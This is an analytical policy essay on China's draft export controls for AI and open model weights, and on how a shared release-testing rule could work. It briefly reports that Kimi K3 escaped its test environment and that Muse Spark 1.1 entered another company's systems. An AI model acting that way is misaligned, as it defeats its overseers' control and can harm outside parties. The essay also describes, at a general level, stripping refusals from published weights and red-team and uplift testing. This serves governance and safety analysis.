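China strictly regulates AI services offered to its own public. Under a regulation in force since August 2023, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Newer rules on companion chatbots bar under-18s from virtual romances and require the service to remind adults every two hours that they are not talking to a person, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a magazine article on the October draft of the rules.

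The 2023 regulation covers services offered to the public in mainland China. It does not apply to developers that only build models or serve only users abroad, so uploading weights to Hugging Face does not trigger it. The regulation may still affect the weights themselves because, as Webster notes, developers train some political restraint into them. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove that restraint with further training.

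Some Chinese companies have kept models closed for commercial reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, and that Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed while publishing most of the Qwen family. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also closed. Alibaba's managers and engineers reportedly disagreed about the company's decision.

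### Why Beijing has favoured open weights

Cheung and Wang trace Beijing's support for open weights mainly to its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. The measured lag is much shorter, at two to seven months, and Liang had a reason to stress the shortage because he was asking investors for money. But the shortage is real, and publishing weights eases it because developers elsewhere improve the models at their own expense and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to models whose weights they hold.

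Open weights also help Chinese companies sell abroad. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company had to release its weights to enter the American market because customers there "just don't accept your API", meaning access hosted by a Chinese company.

The Chinese government has its own uses for open model weights. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. In July, 29 countries joined the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, through which China promises to help poorer countries with AI. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

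A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights does little to endanger China, because few people have enough computing power to use the biggest models at a threatening scale. The United States does, but it already has better models. This argument is reasonable for states but less convincing for criminals, who could buy a machine able to run Kimi K3 for a few hundred thousand dollars or rent one for much less. It also becomes weaker as Chinese models approach the frontier.

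Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict the publication of model weights, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely and could trace most attempts to reach a large audience. Attacks by hackers are more likely to do so, since they can use a published Chinese model against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones. Some Chinese scholars already want limits. Huang Li proposes banning the publication of weights for a list of models, including any that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would have prevented the publication of weights for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

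### The talks of summer 2026

Chinese officials began discussing limits with companies in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. Reuters revealed the talks on 7 July and named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies.

The officials considered export restrictions or licences for both closed and open-weight models, limits on funding for AI start-ups, and a plan to make leaking or stealing AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks also covered models that companies had not yet released. The toughest option, according to The Wire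 China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), was to bar the public release of the most advanced models.

Nine days after the Reuters report, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed this. On 17 July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a final decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability". He thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July.

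Accounts of the talks often mention a scheme with three tiers, but it came from a separate meeting. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, proposed it in May at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court:

1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only file details with a regulator.
2. Frontier open-source technology would face real export controls and a security assessment.
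3. Developers would in principle not open-source technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

By late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining similar reasoning to a general audience. That suggests official interest in the idea, but it doesn't show that the ministry had adopted Chen's version.

### Announcement No. 48

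On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technology export controls (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

The catalogue divides technology into three classes, as the Ministry of Commerce (2025) explained when it last revised the list. Nobody may export prohibited technologies, and exporting restricted ones requires a licence. Companies may freely export everything else, though they must register the contract. The October draft would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26. Rong and the ministry's spokesperson describe the main AI entries.

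| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data"; the core technology of models that meet a size, training or ranking test |
| Hacking | AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Agents | High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set thresholds, such as planning a chain of 20 or more subtasks with high accuracy |
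| Chips | None among the main entries | Designs for advanced AI processors and memory |
| Computing clusters | None among the main entries | Technology for linking and managing 10,000 or more AI chips |

In Chinese data law, "core data" bears directly on national security or the foundations of the economy, and "important data" could cause serious harm if it leaked. The data rules apply to models of any size, so a small model trained on military records could face a ban that a much larger model avoids.

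For other large models, meeting any one of three tests is enough:

- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The exemptions matter as much as the tests. The ministry's spokesperson described them in answers reported by the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

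China's draft controls allow a Chinese company to let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without a licence. The controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country, and these users receive only the model's answers, not the model itself. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view of hosted access in its June directive to Anthropic. China's draft also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

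Second, the controls do not cover AI technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. American export rules have a similar exclusion, so neither country's rules generally cover weights once they are public.

Third, open-sourcing a restricted AI technology qualifies for an automatic licence or similar easing, which the spokesperson described as "即报即出" (roughly, "declare it and it can go"). Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad or do joint research using foreign resources would get the same treatment.

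For AI, the Ministry of Commerce has proposed making posting a file online one of the easiest kinds of export. Its October 2025 announcement on rare-earth technology was much stricter. It made revealing controlled technology to the public without permission punishable unless the technology was already public, so a company could break the law just by posting a file online (Ministry of Commerce, 2025).

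### Kimi K3 before and after publication

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it passes the size test by a wide margin. It probably does not pass the training test. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so the amount of text needed to reach the threshold is

10^26 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 160 trillion tokens.

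Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Even with a much larger data set and extensive reinforcement learning, K3's training may well have used fewer than 10^26 operations. The size test counts all of a model's parameters, including the many that are inactive for any given token, so it covers models like K3 that Chinese developers have designed to save computing power.

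K3 would need no licence, because Moonshot published it almost three months before the draft. Suppose instead that Moonshot had finished K3 after the rules took effect.

| What happens to the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Moonshot sells access through an app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Moonshot gives the unpublished weights to a foreign company to run | Licence needed, which officials can refuse |
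| Moonshot runs the unpublished model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Moonshot publishes the weights | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Anyone copies, alters or hosts the published weights | Outside the controls |
| Moonshot sells the technology behind an unpublished successor to a foreign buyer | Licence needed |

The second row could cause some inconvenience even for an open release. Several American hosting companies had K3 running on the day of publication. If they received the weights early to prepare, that transfer would have needed a licence under the draft, even though anyone could download the same file a few days later. Moonshot could avoid the problem by publishing first and letting the hosts set up the model afterwards.

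Rong applies the tests to other models. Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but only ERNIE is fully closed, so the exclusion for public technology does not cover it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is below the limit. Rong counts it among the world's ten best models, so it would have met the third test, but DeepSeek had already published it under a permissive licence.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag varied by six months from one test to another, and its place in a top ten could vary just as much. Its rank also depends on whether several versions of one company's model are counted separately. A rule shared by several countries would have to specify whose ranking to use. A model that was seventh in the world in October might be fifteenth by March, and its technology would then no longer meet the test. That may be deliberate,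 since the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

The hacking entries could allow a much stricter policy. A strong general-purpose model can find vulnerabilities and write malicious code, even if its developer trained it for ordinary programming. Officials could read the entry on malicious code as covering only specialised attack tools, but a broader reading might include the unpublished weights of a future Kimi or GLM model. An automatic licence would presumably not help then, because companies cannot get a licence for a prohibited technology.

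### The registration duty already in force

The licensing rules were only a draft in October, but the same announcement imposed an immediate, temporary registration requirement. Since 16 October, companies have had to register online with the ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

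The announcement lists four situations that require registration:

- A Chinese owner transfers the technology to someone abroad.
- A Chinese owner licenses it for use abroad.
- The owner or controller of the technology changes from a Chinese to a foreign person or company.
- The ministry specifically asks for registration.

Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. When registering, they must give details of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds for refusing a registration. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), points out that the duty also applies to cross-border investments and corporate deals, which companies may not think of as exports.

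The form suits a sale better than an open release, because someone who uploads weights publicly has no single recipient or destination, and usually no price. Publication is also not named among the four situations, though an open licence does permit use abroad.

In practice, companies seem to be registering open releases. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so since the announcement. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation saying that the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official approval. The Chinese wording in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) is closer to saying that they completed the registration formalities and then the open-sourcing and overseas licensing, which fits a filing better than a permit.

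The account did not name the models, and neither company had replied to Reuters when Stan wrote. Yuyuan Tantian is close to the government and was trying to calm fears that China was closing its AI industry to foreigners, so it had a reason to pick two cases that went smoothly. But if its report is right, registration and release together took no more than six days, compared with 13 days for the first GPT-5.6 preview alone.

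Other Chinese weights were available in the same weeks. Epoch AI was testing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in October. On 4 November, 19 days after the registration duty began, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a shorter lag at release than K3. If the duty had seriously delayed releases, that lag would probably have been longer.

### Safety, assets, bargaining or routine

The ministry gives safety as its first reason for controlling AI. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and said that AI must stay under human control. The ban on exporting such technology fits that aim, but the treatment of large models doesn't fit it well. A foreign company that wanted a private copy of an unpublished model would need a licence, and officials could ask who it was and what it planned to do.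 Yet a developer could publish the same model under an automatic licence, making it available to anyone, including hackers. If the main purpose were to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, publication would need the closest review.

The aim of protecting Chinese technology from foreign buyers explains more of the text. Rong connects the draft with Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent that became popular in 2025. The company behind it moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer, and in December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese officials opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August Manus announced that the deal was cancelled and that it would operate independently. The October announcement requires advance registration of any transfer of listed technology to a foreign owner,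 so officials would learn of a similar deal before it closed.

Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, offers a similar explanation in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). He said regular updates keep China's most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. The same draft also covers solar manufacturing and new drugs, two fields in which China is strong.

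Publishing weights gives away one model, an asset the rules supposedly protect, but the developer keeps its training methods, data, staff and next model, and gains users, publicity and outside improvements. Letting developers publish weights while stopping them from selling their companies is consistent with wanting the technology to spread from China without leaving Chinese control.

Some people see the draft as a bargaining tool, partly because of its timing. Xi had visited the United States the month before, and the two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and open a dialogue on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told reporters that the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might retaliate. Rong also describes a legal list of controlled technologies as something China can bring to international negotiations on AI.

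China has used such lists in disputes before. In August 2020, weeks after President Trump ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the same catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. A month after announcing the 2025 rare-earth rule, China suspended it for a year as part of a truce with Washington. But according to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began work on the AI draft in the first half of 2026, before the autumn talks, and revised the AI entries over several months in response to companies' comments. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers who took part, told the account that many of the companies' suggestions were adopted in the published version. The government may therefore have prepared the rules for other reasons and then found the timing useful.

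The ministry calls the draft routine and says it targets no particular country. It has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. But this draft would add 40 technologies, while the 2023 and 2025 revisions together added only five and removed 37.

Asset protection therefore seems to best explain most of the AI entries, while safety explains the ones on hacking. A government that mainly wants to keep ownership and expertise at home has little reason to delay open releases, and might relax its controls in a trade deal. If it becomes more worried about hacking, it already has the tests and the licensing system it would need.

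### After the comments

The public could comment until 15 November. The ministry has no deadline for publishing the final catalogue. One earlier revision took about a year, from a draft at the end of 2022 to the final version on 21 December 2023, and another took about six months, from January to July 2025. At the same pace, the new catalogue would arrive between about April and October 2027, after the nine months that Andrew Curran allowed for either government to give way.

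The final version may also be milder. *因时而变* (Duan, Lu et al., 2024), a law firm's analysis of the 2023 revision, found that the ministry narrowed or clarified several entries on new technologies after hearing from industry. That revision cut the whole catalogue from 164 entries to 134. This time, according to Yuyuan Tantian, companies mainly want to know whether clearer compliance instructions will follow.

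The commentator Catherine Thorbecke concluded in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. The automatic licence is the most important provision to watch, because if officials kept every threshold the same but tested each model before granting the licence, China would have a mandatory release gate for open weights. A Chinese wait of C months would add C months to the public lead of American models, just as an American wait of H months subtracts H. Under the draft's automatic licence, C is close to zero.

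## What a common release rule would have to specify

The American measures have so far delayed hosted models, while China's draft covers technology that leaves the country. A release rule common to both countries would have to specify which models it covers, what counts as a release, how testers examine a model, how long testing may delay its release, and whether open and closed models are treated the same.

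### Which models the rule covers

Lawmakers have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how they manage risks, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and China's draft uses the same number as one of its three tests. A developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training begins, so it knows early whether the rule will apply.

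But the threshold misses many of the best models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

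Even if the threshold covered Fable 5, it might not cover the next model of equal ability. Nesov supposes that training Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods found since then make training about three times as efficient. A developer could then train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better algorithms increase training efficiency about sixfold a year.

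*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If progress is sixfold a year, cutting the threshold to a tenth offsets only about 15 months of it. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders can't check this, since laboratories generally keep these figures secret. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. A release rule would have missed that case at any threshold, because OpenAI had never released the model responsible.

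Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories use it to set common limits on development. It would make a poor trigger for a release rule because, in Kaplan's data, a model can be more capable than another without having a lower loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so only comparisons within one company mean much. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining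 just as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model but not of a closed one. Özcan and colleagues call size an imperfect proxy for risk, but a useful one when models differ greatly in size. In mid-2025, some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times as large as others. Size is a much worse guide to risk near a cut-off. DeepSeek V4 Pro is below China's threshold of 2 trillion parameters, and any developer could stay below it by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

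A rule that covers the ten top-ranked models never goes out of date, but it applies whether or not any of them is dangerous. If 15 models can attack a company's network, the rule leaves out at least five of them. A developer also can't be sure of its own rank until it sees what its competitors release.

Testing what a model can do comes closest to the actual concern. China's draft does this for agents. According to Rong, one of its tests is whether an agent can split a job into at least 20 linked subtasks with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. A harmless office assistant might pass that test, so it measures skill rather than danger. Indexes that pool many benchmarks can miss a dangerous model, because a model that is ordinary overall can be excellent at hacking.

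*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no capability scale has equal units, so a ten-point gain may mean more at one point on the scale than at another. A trigger needs only a cut-off, so unequal units matter less for it than the fact that the same models rank differently on different tests.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it misses | What it covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
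| Training compute | Before training | Efficiently trained models | Large but clumsy models |
| Parameter count | Before training | Strong models just under the line | Large models that have fallen behind |
| World ranking | After competitors' releases | A dangerous model in eleventh place | Harmless models in the top ten |
| Tested capability | After training | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Few models, if the test fits the danger |

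The best trigger would probably combine compute and test scores. Any model trained with at least 10^25 operations, or scoring above a set level on a short automated test, would go to full testing, and only the results of the full tests could delay its release. Setting the compute threshold too low would lead to some unnecessary tests, which is a much smaller mistake than exempting a frontier model.

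### What counts as a release

The June directive and China's draft both treat AI as an export, but they control different acts.

| Act | US directive of June | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner abroad uses the model through an app | Licence needed | Outside the controls |
| The developer's foreign employee uses it at the home office | Licence needed | Apparently outside, since nothing leaves China |
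| A foreign company gets a private copy of unpublished weights | Presumably licence needed, since it could then use the model | Licence needed |
| The developer publishes the weights | Not addressed, as both models were closed | Automatic licence or similar easing |

China's draft would not have let officials keep foreigners off Fable 5, because those users never received the weights. Under a directive like the one Anthropic received, Moonshot would have needed a licence before foreigners could use Kimi K3's hosted service. Publishing the weights is the only step that nobody can reverse, and neither measure would have stopped Moonshot from doing it.

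Neither line closely matches the risk of misuse. The directive depended on a user's nationality, but an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one. The draft depends on whether technology crosses China's border, and the ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). But hackers could get weights published in a member country as easily as weights published anywhere else.

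A common rule could define a release as the moment when anyone outside the developer and its approved testers can use a model or hold its weights. It would have to treat use and possession as separate events, since a company can cut off access to a model but can't take back its weights. For K3, the two events were about ten days apart. Giving the weights to a few hosting companies under contract falls between the two. The developer can require those companies to keep filters on and log requests, but one leak would make the weights public.

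Adapted models make it harder to define which models the rule covers. People have made more than 200,000 models from Qwen alone. If the rule counted only the computing used in the adaptation, a short retraining that turned a good programming model into a good hacking model would not be covered. If it also counted the original's training, a hobbyist who taught a large model to write recipes would need permission. The rule could instead require testing the original in the most dangerous form that someone could easily give it. Adaptations would then need no new test unless they used enough extra computing to go beyond what the testers had tried.

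### Testing a model that anyone can alter

The American review measures only hacking. According to Zhang, nearly all the safety policies AI companies have published set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so developers roughly agree on which dangers to test. A common rule would need a separate threshold for each danger, because a model that is weak at hacking could still help someone make a pathogen.

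Officials might also want to test whether a model stays inside the environment its operators set up. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that researchers saw Kimi K3 escape its test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's systems. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 did enter another company's systems, after an outside testing firm misconfigured the test. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after putting the model on sale. A rule requiring developers to report such incidents before release would have given officials and customers time to react.

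Zhang describes three kinds of test. Automated tests set a model many tasks and score the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of novices who simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates is the model's contribution. These trials give the most direct evidence, but they need people and laboratories, so they are hard to fit into a few weeks.

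None of these tests can clear a model completely. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A common rule therefore needs a standard of evidence that does not require proof of safety.

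For a hosted model, testers should examine the model together with its filters, because that is what ordinary customers and attackers with ordinary accounts would get. An attacker can remove the protections from published weights, so testers of an open-weight model need at least two altered copies: one with its refusals trained away and one trained further in the dangerous skill. The second copy is needed because some dangerous abilities may be only partly developed in the published version.

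Countries have to choose how hard testers should try, because a tester with a few hundred dollars and one with a state agency's budget will produce different models and different scores. Two countries won't get comparable results unless they fix the imagined attacker's budget and skill in advance, as Zhang recommends. Testers should also leave a margin for techniques that people discover later, since nobody can withdraw released weights.

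Current evidence gives little reason to rely on safeguards in published weights. MacCarthy says that removing them can take only minutes. He cites a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that the refusal was gone but not that the instructions would work. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which otherwise harmless retraining damaged safeguards and standard tests often missed the damage.

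These examples don't give a failure rate for current models. Testers should assume that a serious attempt to remove a model's safeguards will succeed until its developer can show otherwise. A developer could instead try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to unlock. That might work for parts of biology, but it is much less promising for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

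MacCarthy argues that removable safeguards are no reason to excuse open-weight models from review, because people can also strip protections from closed models by retraining or distilling them. He is right that open-weight models should be reviewed, but the two cases are not equal. A company that lets customers retrain a hosted model can inspect the result and close the account, and distillation produces a different and usually weaker model. His argument is stronger for ordinary users, most of whom will never remove the safeguards, so the published version should be tested too.

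Developers know their models best, but they also want to sell them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes placing outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to its internal risk teams'. Access alone may not be enough to persuade a foreign government. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Officials in Beijing would have to take such conclusions largely on trust, as officials in Washington would with a Chinese evaluator.

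Open weights make checking easier, since anyone with the hardware can repeat a test. Yuyuan Tantian argues more broadly that testing a model costs far less than training one, so governments and institutes that could never build a frontier model can still assess one. This is truer of automated hacking tests than of uplift trials. Before a developer publishes the weights, outside testers have the advantage of open weights only if the developer gives them a copy. When British and American testers examined K3 in July, Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what they could run.

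### How long a hold lasts and what ends it

The existing measures differ on timing. The June directive and the request to OpenAI set no limit, the August framework allows up to 30 days before trusted partners get a model, and China's draft would approve open releases almost automatically. A common rule would need a single time limit, which should start when the testers have everything they need. Otherwise a developer could use up most of the time by handing over the weights late, or officials could extend the wait by asking for more.

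Four events could reasonably end a hold:

- The model passes the tests.
- The developer fixes the problem, as Anthropic did with its new filter for Fable 5.
- An equally dangerous substitute becomes public, so that further delay protects hardly anyone.
- The deadline passes and the testers have not made a written finding of danger.

The written finding matters because a developer can't fix or contest a problem that officials won't describe. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had still not explained its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it lifted them. Officials can tell a developer which test its model failed while keeping the details of an attack secret.

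Inconclusive test results are the hardest case, and they may become the norm if Krueger is right. Blocking release whenever results are inconclusive could let officials keep almost every frontier model off the market, while allowing it could let a dangerous model out because the tests were weak. The rule can depend on whether a release is reversible. A company can withdraw a hosted model, so it could go on sale with close monitoring. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so doubt about them could justify one fixed-length extension of the review.

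The rule would also have to specify what happens to a model that still fails when the extension ends. MacCarthy thinks reviews have force only if the government bans models that fail. A ban would turn a delay into a licensing system, which neither the August framework nor the White House Accord provides for. A milder option is the tiered release that Özcan and colleagues favour, in which developers open a model further as they show that it is safe. The developer might keep selling hosted access, publish a weaker version, and share the full weights with vetted researchers.

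### Equal treatment and the risk a release adds

The simplest rule would put every model of equal ability through the same process. MacCarthy's best argument for this is the example of Meta, which planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the closed model that got out of its test. Publishing the new version's weights doesn't make it any less likely to get out of a test too. Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes some way towards such a rule. It calls for developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release, though it notes that nobody can monitor published weights afterwards.

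The same process need not mean the same wait, because publishing weights gives attackers more than hosting does. But a longer wait for weights would fall mainly on China, whose leading laboratories publish most of their best models. With a Chinese lag of L months, a hold of H months on hosted models and a wait of W months for published weights, the gap between the American hosted model and the Chinese weights is

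(L + W) − H.

If Chinese models lag American ones by three months and every release is delayed by one month, the gap stays at three months. If open weights are delayed by three months and hosted models by one, the gap grows to five. Chinese officials could fairly say that this second rule favours American companies, even if its text never mentioned a country. Americans could reply that a Chinese developer may also sell hosted access after one month. That reply is weaker in the American market, where customers have been reluctant to use services hosted by Chinese companies.

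An alternative is to judge each release by the risk it adds to what is already available, which researchers call marginal risk. In its simplest form,

added risk = risk after the release − risk without it.

This standard accounts for substitutes, since a published model adds a great deal if it is the first at a new level of hacking ability but almost nothing if it is the tenth. It also gives a reason why weights might be released later than a hosted model with the same abilities, without presuming against openness.

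The difficulty is that nobody can observe the risk "without it". Zhang notes that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. OpenAI's test of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, before its release in August 2025, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On hands-on knowledge relevant to biological risks, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss.

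gpt-oss seemed to add little compared with those open rivals, but it added much more compared with a world where nobody had such a model. The closed model is the worst baseline because it had monitoring and filters that gpt-oss would lack once someone downloaded it. OpenAI's report concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and the company published the model anyway. Designers of an uplift trial face the same choice of baseline when they decide what the comparison group may use. Any model will look more dangerous if that group is limited to a search engine than if it already has last month's best open weights.

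A moving baseline also lets risk accumulate. If each release may add three points of risk, ten releases can add 30 without any one breaking the limit. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but it would hold back models that already have substitutes. A yearly cap on the total risk that members' releases may add would be a reasonable compromise. Two laboratories with equal models could each argue that its own release would add no risk because the other was about to release. The baseline should therefore include only models that people can already get, not models that have only been announced.

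### One model, released in two ways

Suppose a model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, has 1.2 trillion parameters, and ranks eighth in the world on one index and thirteenth on another. It would not meet China's compute or size test, and its rank would depend on the index used. Because it exceeds 10^25 operations, it would require full testing under the combined trigger.

The figures in this example are invented. Testers give the model M 41 known browser flaws and count how many it can use to take complete control of a machine. M succeeds with two when testers attack through the company's hosted service and try to get round its filters. A copy without refusals succeeds with seven, and a copy with extra training in hacking succeeds with nine. The best public weights, altered in the same way, succeed with one. The rule lets a release exceed that public baseline by up to three.

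| | M as a hosted service | M as published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Version that counts | Model with filters | Most dangerous altered copy |
| Flaws it can use | 2 | 9 |
| Added to what is public | 1 | 8 |
| Tests end | Day 20 | Day 30 |
| Result | On sale from day 20 | Held until day 120 at the latest, unless M still fails |

The company can sell hosted access from day 20, whether it is American or Chinese. If a developer outside the scheme publishes weights on day 75 that can use seven of the flaws, M's weights would add only two more, so the hold would end and the company could publish them. Hackers would gain a dangerous model that day even if M were still held, and the rule would have delayed them by 45 days from the end of testing.

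Two governments that agreed on every other part of the rule could still reach opposite decisions about M if they chose different baselines. If the rule compared M with the best closed models at full strength, which might succeed with 20 flaws, M's weights would add nothing and could be released on day 30. If it compared M with a world without AI, the weights would still fail on day 75, and a competitor would give away a similar model while the company waited.

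## How several countries could keep to the same rule

A government that holds back a dangerous model puts itself at a disadvantage, and the delay protects people only until another country releases an equally dangerous model. So each government's willingness to wait depends partly on what it expects the others to do. Each government also needs a way to make its own developers wait. The American framework is voluntary and China's draft would automatically license open releases, so neither government yet has a procedure that would hold its developers to a common rule.

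### When waiting pays

Suppose that American and Chinese laboratories finish equally dangerous models at the same time. Each government can gate its model, which means holding it until it passes the tests, or let the developer release it at once. Commey describes a laboratory's interest as its profit minus the share of the harm that it has to bear. A government's interest has a similar form, and three invented numbers are enough to show the problem:

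- Gating costs a country c = 1 in lost sales and delayed use.
- A country that releases alone takes m = 4 in customers and influence from the other, which loses the same amount.
- If both gate, attackers have neither model, and each country gains v = 3 in safety. If either releases, nobody gets this gain.

If both release, each country gets 0. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese one second.

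| | China gates | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| US gates | 2, 2 | −5, 4 |
| US releases | 4, −5 | 0, 0 |

If China gates, the US gets 2 by gating and 4 by releasing. If China releases, the US gets −5 by gating and 0 by releasing. Either way, the US does better by releasing, and so does China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both release and get 0, although each would get 2 if both gated.

Suppose the countries that buy most AI services keep untested models off their markets. A country that releases alone then takes only 1 from the other country instead of 4.

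| | China gates | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| US gates | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| US releases | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

Gating is now the better reply to gating (2 against 1), but releasing is still the better reply to releasing (0 against −2). Both countries could settle on either, depending on how far they trust each other. If the US thinks China will gate with probability q, it expects qv − c − (1 − q)m from gating and qm from releasing. Gating is better when

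q > (c + m) / v.

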